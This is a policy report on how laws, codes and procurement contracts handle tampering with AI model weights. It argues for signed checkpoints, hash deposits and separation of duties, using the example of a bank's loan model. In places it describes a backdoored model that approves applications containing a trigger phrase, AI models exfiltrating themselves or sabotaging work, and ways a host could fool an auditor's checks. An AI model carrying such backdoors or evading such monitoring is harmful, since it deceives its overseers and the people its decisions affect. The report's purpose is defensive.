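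Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and give the models and their physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, which the article doesn't define.

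### The EU Code of Practice

A voluntary code from 2025 fills in some of the detail. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes one way to comply with Article 55. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would need it. Its Appendix 4 lists security measures for weights that the developer hasn't released, including these:

- The developer keeps a secure register of every device and location where the weights are stored.
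- It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and keeps the keys in a security chip.
- It protects the weights during use with confidential computing "as appropriate", in attested TEEs.
- It checks the background of anyone who might get read or write access to the weights.
- It limits how many people can reach the weights directly, and reviews access permissions at least every six months.

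The appendix also treats AI models as possible insiders and says developers should guard against models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. The only measure it lists specifically against sabotage is checking the training data for signs of tampering. It mentions neither signed checkpoints nor a second person's approval for changes to the weights. If the training engineer swapped the loan model after the tests, a check of the training data wouldn't reveal it. The general access controls might stop the engineer, but not one who needs write access for ordinary work.

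A developer may replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective if it justifies the choice in a report to the EU's AI Office. One lab could therefore present two-person signing as its protection against sabotage, and another could present background checks.

The Code comes closest to separation of duties in its rules for managers. One accepted way to comply is to have an executive monitor how the company manages serious risks, provided that executive is not also responsible for research or product development. This is a sensible rule against conflicts of interest, but it only divides job responsibilities, so it doesn't prevent an engineer's account from overwriting a checkpoint.

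The Code's security commitment also exempts many models. It doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, and it stops applying once the developer publishes the weights. Both exemptions make sense for preventing theft, since a thief gains little from stealing something inferior to a free download. They make much less sense for preventing tampering, because a swapped checkpoint can harm a bank just as much when the model is exempt, and impostors can start offering fake copies as soon as the weights are public. The commitment's stated purpose is to prevent unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, so the drafters were probably more concerned with secrecy than integrity.

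### Three US state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the relevant duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's law doesn't cover a company that only hosts or uses someone else's model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so neither the bank nor its cloud host would have to comply with it.

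The three laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template". Each requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that includes how it secures unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That wording appears in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

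This is a better description of the problem than Article 15 gives, because it covers insiders and treats alteration as seriously as theft. But the developer only has to describe its own practices and then follow them. New York requires the description to be "in detail", but none of the three laws sets a minimum. A developer would satisfy the clause by promising two signatures on every release, and might also satisfy it by promising to restrict access to authorised staff.

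A promise in the framework is binding, however. If a developer promises to require two signatures for a release and then lets one person release a checkpoint, it has violated its own framework, and the state can seek a penalty. Signed records would help show whether the developer kept the promise. But the risk of a penalty also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise as little as possible.

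| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

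California's date comes from the law firm Alston & Bird. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models.

The reporting duty covers much less than the framework does. In all three states, unauthorised modification of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an engineer at a frontier lab altered a model so that it approved fraudulent loans, and a bank lost $50 million, the lab wouldn't have to report the alteration under that definition. The EU Code is broader, since it covers serious harm to property and serious breaches of cybersecurity, including the theft of weights.

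### Illinois's yearly audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the audit as the law's main advance over the other two. Earlier drafts of New York's law also required outside audits, but the final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

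From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends one to the state.

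This audit is the most likely way for signed checkpoints to become important in US law. If the framework promises that nobody can alter a released model alone, an auditor can confirm little from a written policy and a few helpful employees, but a good deal more from three valid signatures on each release, made with keys that different people control.

Illinois also requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims", but it doesn't require the summaries to include the model's hash. Without the hash, a program can read that a model passed a test but can't match that result to a model file.

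### The White House accord and the UK code

At the federal level, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in late September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

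Those standards will matter more than the accord's general promises. They could specify who may alter a checkpoint and what evidence each change must leave, or merely require the company to have a policy. The White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) comes closest to requiring attested checkpoints. Under provision 8.1.2, developers "shall" release hashes of any model components they make available to others, so that recipients can check that the components are authentic. The code is voluntary, but "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who follows it. The government also intended the code to become the basis of a global standard.

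Other provisions resemble separation of duties without using the term. Under them, developers should keep separate environments for development and tuning, enforce the separation technically, and give each account only the access it needs. They should also log changes to system prompts, which would have helped in the Grok case, and rerun evaluations on any released model they plan to use.

The hash provision is useful but incomplete, because the code doesn't call for developers to sign the hash or publish it anywhere other than the download page. The provision also covers only components that the developer hands over. The bank in the example receives answers, not files, so the model's developer wouldn't have to give it any hashes.

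### What a signed record could prove

The table separates what the texts ask for from what an attested checkpoint could contribute.

| Requirement | What an attested checkpoint could help to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Declared accuracy (AI Act, Article 15) | The score belongs to this exact file | Whether the test was honest and relevant |
| Register of all stored copies (EU Code) | A stored copy is identical to the registered one | Whether unregistered copies exist |
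| New assessment before a materially changed model goes on sale (EU Code) | The files have changed since the last assessment | Whether the change is material |
| Protection of weights from unauthorised changes (state laws) | Nobody altered the file after the approvers signed | What happened before they signed |
| Yearly audit (Illinois) | Which files the developer approved, and whose keys signed | Whether the developer also ran files that it never recorded |
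| Published hashes (UK code) | A download matches the developer's file, if the hash comes from a safe source | Whether the developer's file was any good |

### Do the reasons hold up?

Legislators have explained why they want information from AI developers, but not why they might want signed checkpoints. California's legislature found that large developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a further step, from trusting developers' documents to verifying them independently. The case for controlling checkpoints therefore has to rest on the individual requirements, some of which support it more strongly than others.

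Safety tests are of little use if the developer can release a different model afterwards. The EU Code therefore requires developers to complete a full new assessment before putting a materially changed model on the market, and the state laws require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" one. Matching hashes prove that two files are identical, and are the simplest way to show that the weights don't require a new assessment.

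A hash is a poor substitute for the legal test, though. Changing the file format gives a new hash even if the model behaves as before. Under the EU Code, giving a model more tools or more computing power to answer each question can count as a material change, although the weights and their hash stay the same. A regulator could use a new hash as a reason to ask questions, but shouldn't assume that nothing has changed just because the hash is the same.

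The tested model and the released one may also differ on purpose. The EU Code gives evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety measures, because that version best reveals what the model can do. A rule that developers may release only the tested file would force them to release the most dangerous version. The regulator instead needs a provenance chain that links the two checkpoints, plus tests of the safety measures on the released one.

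Nobody can judge a model by reading its weights, as Mendoza-Smith's nine-dollar edit illustrated. This is a good reason to require tests but a weaker one to require signatures, which only let evaluators, and later the public, confirm which set of weights the evaluators examined. The EU Code therefore asks developers to give outside evaluators proper access to the model and enough time to test it, suggesting at least 20 business days for most tests.

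The risk from insiders is the best argument for separation of duties. A lab's engineers may have legitimate access to its weights, so measures against outsiders do little to stop them. There is little public evidence of insiders secretly altering a leading lab's weights. In the best-known insider case, somebody changed Grok's prompt rather than its weights. But a lab without signed records might never notice an altered checkpoint, so the shortage of known cases isn't very reassuring.

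Regulators may make this risk worse if they concentrate on theft. The EU Code tells developers to limit the number of people with direct access to the weights. Cutting that number from 50 to 5 leaves far fewer people who could steal them, but if each of the five can also replace a checkpoint alone, there are fewer colleagues to notice. A rule can guard against both theft and unauthorised changes by keeping the group small and requiring two of its members to sign each change.

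Investigators need to know which model caused an incident. Under the EU Code, a developer must identify the model involved and analyse the root cause. The drafters want records kept from the start because relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of a serious incident. Logging the model's hash with each answer would be an easy way to keep the most basic of those records.

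The hash alone isn't enough, because nobody can rebuild a deleted checkpoint from it. The Code requires developers to keep documentation of incidents for at least five years but doesn't mention keeping the checkpoint itself in that rule. Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle. If it costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping a 1.4 TB checkpoint for five years costs:

1.4 × 20 × 60 = $1,680

A regulator that wants incidents to be traceable should probably require developers to keep every checkpoint they have put into service, along with its settings and prompt.

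Finally, auditors need evidence that the developer can't rewrite. Suppose someone served an altered checkpoint for 10 days in a year, and the auditor inspects the running model on one random day. The chance of catching it is:

10 ÷ 365 = 2.7%

If the serving system instead records the hash of every model it loads, in a log that nobody can secretly edit, the auditor can check the whole year in one visit. Interviews and policy documents don't make that possible. The check only works if the log is complete, so the auditor also has to test whether a machine can load a model without making an entry.

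### Committing checkpoints to an outside body

A developer can't rewrite a record undetected after giving its hash to someone else. Ahi and colleagues suggested publishing the hashes of training data before training starts, and the same idea works for checkpoints. Yonadav Shavit proposed a more demanding version in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on how governments could enforce rules on large training runs. The AI chips would occasionally save snapshots of the weights for inspectors to retrieve, and the developer would keep enough information to prove how it had trained them.

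A simple scheme for the loan model could work like this:

1. The developer hashes the checkpoint at agreed moments, such as when it goes to the evaluation team and when the release officer approves it.
2. The developer sends each hash to an outside body with a label, such as "sent for evaluation".
3. The outside body records the time and returns a signed receipt.
4. If an auditor later wants to examine the model, the developer produces the files, and the auditor compares their hash with the record.

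Suppose the developer deposits the hash 6 with the outside body in March. In June, the model turns out to approve any application that contains a certain phrase, and the developer tries to hide this by giving investigators a harmless checkpoint with the hash 9. The outside body has no record of 9, so it can detect the substitution without seeing the weights.

The label matters as much as the hash. If the developer deposits the hashes of 50 unlabelled checkpoints, it can later pick whichever one makes it look best, and that one will match the record. The developer could also run a checkpoint that it never deposited. To prevent this, the serving system has to reject any model without a receipt, and a remote attestation has to show outsiders that the machine runs this serving system.

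The EU's AI Office already receives developers' model reports, so it could easily accept hashes as well. An auditor could hold them, but the developer pays the auditor and may hire a different one next year. A public transparency log makes changes easy to detect, but it reveals when a developer finishes each model. Whichever outside body holds the hashes needs little expertise, because it only stores short numbers and the times they arrived. It must record those times honestly, and depositing each hash with two unrelated bodies would make backdating harder.

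No law discussed here requires such deposits, and Illinois's rules might even hinder an informal version. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may restrict what an auditor writes down, copies or takes away. A cautious auditor might then be unable to compare this year's records with last year's. Auditors should therefore ask for permission to keep hashes of the records they have seen, since a SHA-256 hash is only 64 characters long and reveals practically nothing about a model's weights.

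### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. Suppose a lab saves 500 checkpoints a day and each is 1.4 TB, which is probably an overestimate, since many experimental models are smaller. At the 32 GB per second of the earlier example, hashing them takes:

500 × 1,400 GB ÷ 32 GB/s = 21,875 seconds, or about 6 hours.

One well-equipped machine could therefore do this every day. The lab could combine the day's hashes into a tree and deposit only the 32-byte root, less than 12 kB a year. Staff time costs more, so a sensible rule would require signatures from several people only for checkpoints that go into service. The burden would be heavier for smaller developers, and California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

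Secrecy is a more reasonable worry, though more for the claims attached to the weights than for the weights themselves. Suppose the developer deposits only the hash of its test score, to prove later that it didn't change the number. There are only 101 whole-number scores from 0 to 100, so a competitor can hash all of them and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to the score before hashing it, and revealing both to the auditor. The dates and number of deposits may still reveal something about the developer's plans, which is a good reason to use a confidential register instead of a public log.

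Specific rules can lead to box-ticking. A rule that "every released checkpoint must carry two valid signatures" is easy to check, but a developer can satisfy it with two keys on one laptop. The EU Code mostly avoids this problem by stating an objective and allowing other methods of meeting it, but this makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer has done enough.

A practical test would help with both approaches. The auditor could ask the developer to give a testing team one employee's normal access, then see whether the team can get an altered, harmless checkpoint into service. If it can, the signatures aren't preventing tampering, however many there are. The EU Code already lists frequent attempts to break into the developer's own systems among its security measures, so this test would be a small addition.

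Regulators also had a good reason not to write a specific technique into law in 2025. OMS, the common signature format, appeared only that June, a few months after the UK code and shortly before the final EU code. A rule written then might have locked developers into an immature format. A legal duty to make every converted model rebuildable would have worked even less well, because Liu and Tsai found much of the necessary information missing. That reason is weaker for the standards that the EU and the accord's signatories are preparing now, at least for signatures on original checkpoints.

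### Who checks the auditors?

Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports unfavorable findings may not be hired again the next year.

The White House accord raises similar worries. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in it and asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly because careless firms could otherwise undercut careful ones. Desai runs a company that sells such audits, and the second article also comes from inside the industry, so both would benefit from rules that favour established firms. The argument is still convincing, because a developer that must hire an auditor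 but faces no standard for what the audit involves has an incentive to buy an easy one.

Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Illinois requires auditors to have experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and many of those people work for the labs or did recently. Under the EU Code, a developer that searches early and still can't find a qualified outside evaluator, for example after a public call open for 20 business days, may go ahead without one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

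Signed records make some of an auditor's work less dependent on the auditor's honesty. If an auditor reports that three people signed every release, a second auditor or the state can check the same signatures and should get the same answer. Nobody can recheck the first auditor's judgement as mechanically, so assessing whether the evaluation team ran the right tests, or whether a release officer could realistically have refused to sign, still depends on the auditor's competence and independence.

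## What do procurement reviewers ask for, and why?

Where the law sets only broad goals, a buyer can still put specific demands into its contract. The bank has good reason to do this, because if someone alters the loan model and it approves bad loans, the bank loses the money and has to explain itself to its supervisors. But the bank can't see who can write to the developer's release folder, or what the cloud host has loaded.

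Suing the vendor afterwards may not help much, because software contracts often cap the vendor's liability, for example at one year's fees. Under that cap, if the bank pays $500,000 a year and an altered model costs it $50 million, it can recover at most 1% of the loss. A procurement reviewer, who vets suppliers before the bank buys from them, therefore wants to know how the vendor prevents such changes. The best time to ask is before the bank signs, when it can still choose another vendor.

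### US defence contracts

Congress writes some of the rules under which the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, buys AI. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, orders the department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must cover insider threats, supply-chain risks such as poisoned data, and "adversarial tampering". The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should provide protection similar to that of national security systems.

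The law defines the covered technology broadly, to include model weights, source code, training data and even the software that evaluates whether a system is trustworthy. Including evaluation software is sensible, because an engineer who can't alter a tested checkpoint might alter that software instead, so that a bad checkpoint passes.

The department must pass the requirements on to contractors by amending its procurement rules or taking similar action. The requirements will apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts the AI under a contract with the department. If the department bought the loan model, both the developer and the cloud host would be covered. The requirements should also fit each company's task, so the developer might have to sign checkpoints and the host to verify them.

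The department has to weigh these benefits against the drawbacks, including slower AI development. This probably favours a narrow rule, such as requiring signatures from several people only on checkpoints delivered to the department.

Section 1513 directs the department to draw on NIST's 800 series of publications as far as feasible. That series includes the controls on separation of duties and two-person approval, so the framework could easily adopt both, even though the section doesn't mention signatures, provenance or separate roles.

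The department doesn't appear to have issued the framework yet. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) says the law sets no deadline for it and requires only a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Binders won't stop bullets* notes that this date has passed. Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC*, a consultancy's guide from after mid-July 2026, still describes the framework as unfinished but lists "core requirements", such as an inventory of AI systems and filters on their inputs. Section 1513 doesn't specify either of these, so the list is best treated as an informed guess.

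Until the framework arrives, a tailoring guide from DoD (2025) covers the security of the department's AI systems, including those that contractors run for it. But the guide lets the people responsible for each system decide which recommended controls are appropriate and feasible, so a vendor can't use it to predict what a particular contract will require.

Other parts of the same act may affect what the department asks for. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes Section 1533, which creates a team to set standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models. If the department tests a model under those standards, it will need to confirm that the contractor delivered the model it tested. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI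 against theft or sabotage by hostile states.

### Who checks the contractors?

Under Section 1513, the framework should extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses how well contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. On 13 July 2026, the department suspended CMMC's second phase, which would have required many contractors to hire outside assessors from 10 November, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026).

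The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses (Air University, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). Contractors seem to agree, as over half of the more than 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for reform (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

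For now, contractors assess themselves, and the government carries out some evaluations of its own. If the AI framework took effect now as an extension of CMMC, many companies would assess their own compliance. The government can sue a contractor under the False Claims Act for a false assessment, but an honest contractor can also mistakenly believe that its engineers can't bypass an approval.

The self-assessments use Revision 2 of NIST Special Publication 800-171, which already requires contractors to separate duties, in nearly the same words as control AC-5. However, its purpose is to keep government information confidential. A contractor could follow it on the systems that hold such information and still let one engineer replace a model stored elsewhere.

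Davies also wants CMMC to depend less on assessments made at a single point in time. Signed records would fit that aim well, because a model can change the day after an assessor leaves, and a department that receives signatures with every release can check them each time.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would demand more from the largest suppliers, those with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to tell the department who has access to model weights and training, report any unauthorised access or sabotage, and certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. The three state laws treat an altered model as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, but this bill has no such condition in Vincent's account. The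 bill is still only a proposal, and the department would again be relying on the supplier's own statements.

### Banks and medical devices

In 2011, long before the current wave of AI, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They told banks to have models validated by people who neither developed nor used them and had no stake in the result. The guidance also covered purchased models, for which banks were to ask vendors for test results and evidence of how they had developed the model. In the loan example, the lending department that wants the model shouldn't be the one to validate it.

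SR 11-7 didn't call for hashes or signatures, but without them a bank's validators may spend two months testing version 3 of a model while its customers get answers from version 4.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks since January 2025. A bank's contract for a critical or important service must give it the right to inspect and audit the supplier. Under more detailed EU rules in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, the people who approve a change to the bank's systems must be independent of those who request or implement it, and the bank must document and reassess emergency changes afterwards. Because these rules apply to the bank, it has a reason to ask its model vendor for the same separation of duties.

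Rules for medical devices deal more directly with changes to a model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make to an AI model, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A hospital still needs to know which version it is running, and a signed record could link that version to the tests the plan required.

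The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, revised in June 2025, comes close to recommending signed checkpoints. It recommends that devices check signatures on their software, reject updates that fail the check, and guard against a return to an older version. If a device contains an AI model, the weights are presumably part of that software. But the guidance mainly protects the device from outsiders, and it doesn't require different people to sign for training, testing and release.

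### The AI Controls Matrix

The most detailed questions come from an industry group. The AI Controls Matrix is a voluntary list of security measures, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explains how an auditor can check them at a company that develops models. A procurement reviewer can use the same checks as questions. These are the most relevant:

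| Subject | What the developer should do | What the auditor should check |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes (MDS-08) | Compare checkpoints with recorded hashes at least once a year, or after any change of hands | Whether every released version has a recorded hash, and who can reach those records |
| Signatures (MDS-09) | Sign models, and verify the signature whenever a model changes hands or a system loads it from storage | How the developer protects its private keys, and whether it signs every version before release |
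| Keys (CEK-02) | Assign roles for managing keys | Whether model developers, infrastructure administrators and key managers have separate duties |
| Access (IAM-04, IAM-09) | Separate duties and powerful accounts | Whether anyone can reach both the raw training data and the production models |
| Approval (CCC-04) | Authorise every change | Who can alter each model in a sample, and whether people without permission can start retraining |
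| Emergencies (CCC-08) | Follow a procedure for exceptions | Whether each exception had a reason, an approver, limits and a later review |
| Logs (LOG-02, LOG-09, LOG-10) | Create and protect audit records | Whether the logs show which model each system loaded, and whether anyone can edit them |

This goes well beyond the laws and codes, particularly in requiring a signature check every time a system loads a model. But the audit steps are weaker than the control, because they only require the auditor to confirm that the developer verifies signatures before deploying or distributing a model. A host might load that model from disk hundreds of times after the first deployment, and an auditor who followed the steps literally wouldn't test those later loads.

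The signing control also doesn't require more than one signer, so a reviewer who wants three signatures has to ask for them. A developer could separate its key managers from its engineers, as CEK-02 requires, and still release models on one officer's signature.

A few of the Cloud Security Alliance's audit guidelines need more editing. For the control on what AI agents can access, the audit steps cover users' consent to training and the removal of their records. None of these steps would reveal whether an agent can approve a release, so auditors will need to use their own judgement, as the Alliance tells them to.

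One of the best checks is in CCC-07, a control on detecting unexpected changes. The auditor creates mismatches between model files or versions and sees whether the developer's monitoring raises an alarm. This is much more convincing than an interview, because monitoring that has never been tested on a mismatched file may not work.

Many of the other steps rely on samples. Suppose the developer released 120 versions in a year, one of them without approval, and the auditor examines 25 at random. The chance of finding the bad one is:

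25 ÷ 120 = 21%

If every release has signed approvals, a program can check all 120 in a few seconds. The auditor can then focus on questions that require human judgment, such as whether the evaluator had enough time to run the tests.

### Six questions from the bank

Suppose the bank's reviewer sends the loan model's developer six questions. A strong answer gives the bank something it can check for itself, rather than a description of what the developer intends to do.

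| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do you sign your checkpoints? | A policy that says the company signs all releases | The signed manifest for the checkpoint with hash 6, with the public key sent separately |
| Who holds the keys? | An organisation chart | A list that links each public key to a role and a person, signed by someone outside the three teams |
| Who approved this version? | A flow chart of the release process | Signed statements from the trainer, evaluator and release officer, all naming hash 6 |
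| Which version answers our requests? | A version name on a web page | A remote attestation that contains the bank's own nonce and covers hash 6 |
| What happens in an emergency? | An incident-response plan | A signed record of every override in the past year, with its reason, expiry and later review |
| Can anyone rewrite your logs? | A statement that the company keeps logs for two years | A daily hash of the log, sent to the bank, and proof that each day's log extends the last |

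The answers are most useful when the reviewer compares them. If the approvals are for hash 6 but the remote attestation shows hash 8, the host is running a model that nobody approved for the bank. If the evaluator's statement is for hash 3, the developer released a different checkpoint from the one it tested. A reviewer could not find either problem by comparing six separate policy documents.

The bank can also compare the logs with the approvals. Suppose the log shows that the host put a new version into service 14 times last year. The developer has full approvals for 12 of them and reports one emergency override:

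14 − 12 − 1 = 1

One change has no explanation. It may be a clerical error, but the bank now knows what to ask about. The comparison also makes it harder for a developer to avoid the question about emergencies. If the developer reports no overrides, the comparison can show whether it had none or did not record them.

In an emergency, the guidelines allow retrospective approval if the situation required it. The bank should accept retrospective approval for stopping the loan model but not for loading a new version.

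The question about key holders is the hardest to answer with evidence, because a signature doesn't show who used the key. The bank could arrange a video call with the trainer, evaluator and release officer, give each a different random number, and have all three sign their numbers at the same time. This would show that three people can each use a key, but it wouldn't rule out copies of those keys or an administrator who controls all three laptops. To check for those, the bank needs an auditor who can inspect the developer's systems.

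Developers also have a legitimate reason not to name the people who can approve a release, since a list of them would help anyone looking for someone to bribe or hack. The developer can replace the names with stable codes, such as "evaluator 2", and let an auditor confirm who the people are.

A policy document is still worth having. If the developer promises in the contract that nobody can release a model alone, and the bank later finds out that someone did, the bank has a much better claim than it would without that promise. But the document will probably help only after something has gone wrong. The contract should therefore also require the developer to keep supplying the evidence, because six good answers given in January don't cover a model released in June.

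### When the buyer gets no files

In this example the bank sends applications over an API, a connection between two companies' software, and gets back only answers. It can still check the signatures on the manifest and the three statements, because these contain hashes rather than the weights. But it needs a remote attestation to link hash 6 to the answers, and the largest AI services mostly don't offer one.

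If the vendor won't provide one, the bank can negotiate for something weaker. Under the guidelines' control CCC-05, a reviewer can ask for the right to stay on a particular version, notice of changes that affect the bank, and the right to refuse an update that makes the model perform worse. Under another control, LOG-16, auditors should check that the developer's logs record the model version with each answer. The bank should ask for that version to include the hash, since a developer can use different weights under the same name.

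The contract also has to define what counts as a change. A developer could alter the system prompt, add a safety filter, or switch to a 4-bit copy of the same model to save money. Each could change who gets a loan. If the contract mentions only "new models", the developer could make all of these changes without telling the bank.

Staying on one version also has drawbacks, because the old version may contain a flaw that the new one fixes, and the developer won't want to maintain it forever. A compromise is a notice period long enough for the bank to validate the replacement. If validation takes eight weeks, 30 days' notice is little use, but 90 days leaves time to find a problem and object.

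The bank can also watch for changes on its own. It could save 200 old applications with the model's decisions and resubmit them every week. If an altered model decides 2% of applications differently, the chance that at least one of the 200 decisions changes is:

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 0.98, or 98%

The bank first needs to know how often decisions vary when nothing has changed, because some models give slightly different answers each time. The test still detects only broad changes. If an engineer alters the model so that it approves any application with a certain phrase, all 200 decisions will stay the same unless one of those applications contains the phrase. A dishonest host might also recognise the repeated applications and send them to the old model.

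For an important decision, the bank may therefore need an outside evaluator to examine the files. At the developer's premises, the evaluator could confirm that the checkpoint's hash is 6, run the loan test and sign the result. The bank would still have to trust the host's claim that it loaded this checkpoint, but it wouldn't have to rely on the developer for the test score.

Large AI companies may refuse to negotiate. A bank that spends $500,000 a year has little influence over a company with billions in revenue. The Pentagon has more, having announced four AI contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each. Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon's requirements to influence security standards in the general market. If they do, the bank could benefit too, because a developer that has built a signing system for the Pentagon can use it for other customers at little extra cost.

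### The burden on small vendors

The same questions are much harder for a company with five employees to answer. One engineer may train the model, run the tests and manage everyone's laptops. The company could issue three keys and get three signatures on every release, but that engineer would effectively control all three keys.

Questionnaires are a burden in themselves. Suppose a small vendor has 40 customers, each of which sends 200 security questions that take an average of 10 minutes to answer:

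40 × 200 × 10 minutes = 80,000 minutes, or about 1,333 hours.

That is about eight months of full-time work for one person, and none of it makes the model safer. If the customers accepted the same six answers, the vendor could publish the evidence once and update it with each release. A shared framework such as the AI Controls Matrix can help, provided reviewers don't each add 200 questions of their own.

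The Pentagon's experience shows the risk of requiring every company to get an outside assessment. In its request for comments, the Pentagon asked companies to name their five most prohibitive costs and difficulties, and how it could make better use of self-attestation, in which a company vouches for its own compliance (SBA Office of Advocacy). Self-attestation is cheap, but it leaves the buyer relying on the vendor's word again. Signed evidence could cost nearly as little, since free signing tools exist and hashing a small model takes seconds. The buyer needs staff who can check the evidence, though, and a small bank may have to share a reviewer with other banks.

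A small vendor can also get the missing independence from outside. An external evaluator could hold the second key, or the bank could hold one itself. If the bank holds a key, it can veto a new version of the loan model, because the serving system won't load that version for the bank until the bank has signed. The guidelines already suggest a similar role for customers in granting certain high-risk access rights. The vendor may then have to keep several versions running for customers who haven't approved the latest one. The vendor's engineer must also be unable to switch off the check, so the cloud host may have to administer it.

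The reviewer should also ask for less when the stakes are lower. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to tailor its requirements to the technology and the contractor's task, and the bank can do the same. A pinned version and a signature from the vendor are probably enough for a tool that summarises internal meetings. The bank should insist on more for the model that decides who gets a loan, which no one person should be able to change alone. If a small vendor can't arrange that even with outside help, the bank can buy the model but use it only to advise a loan officer who makes the decision.
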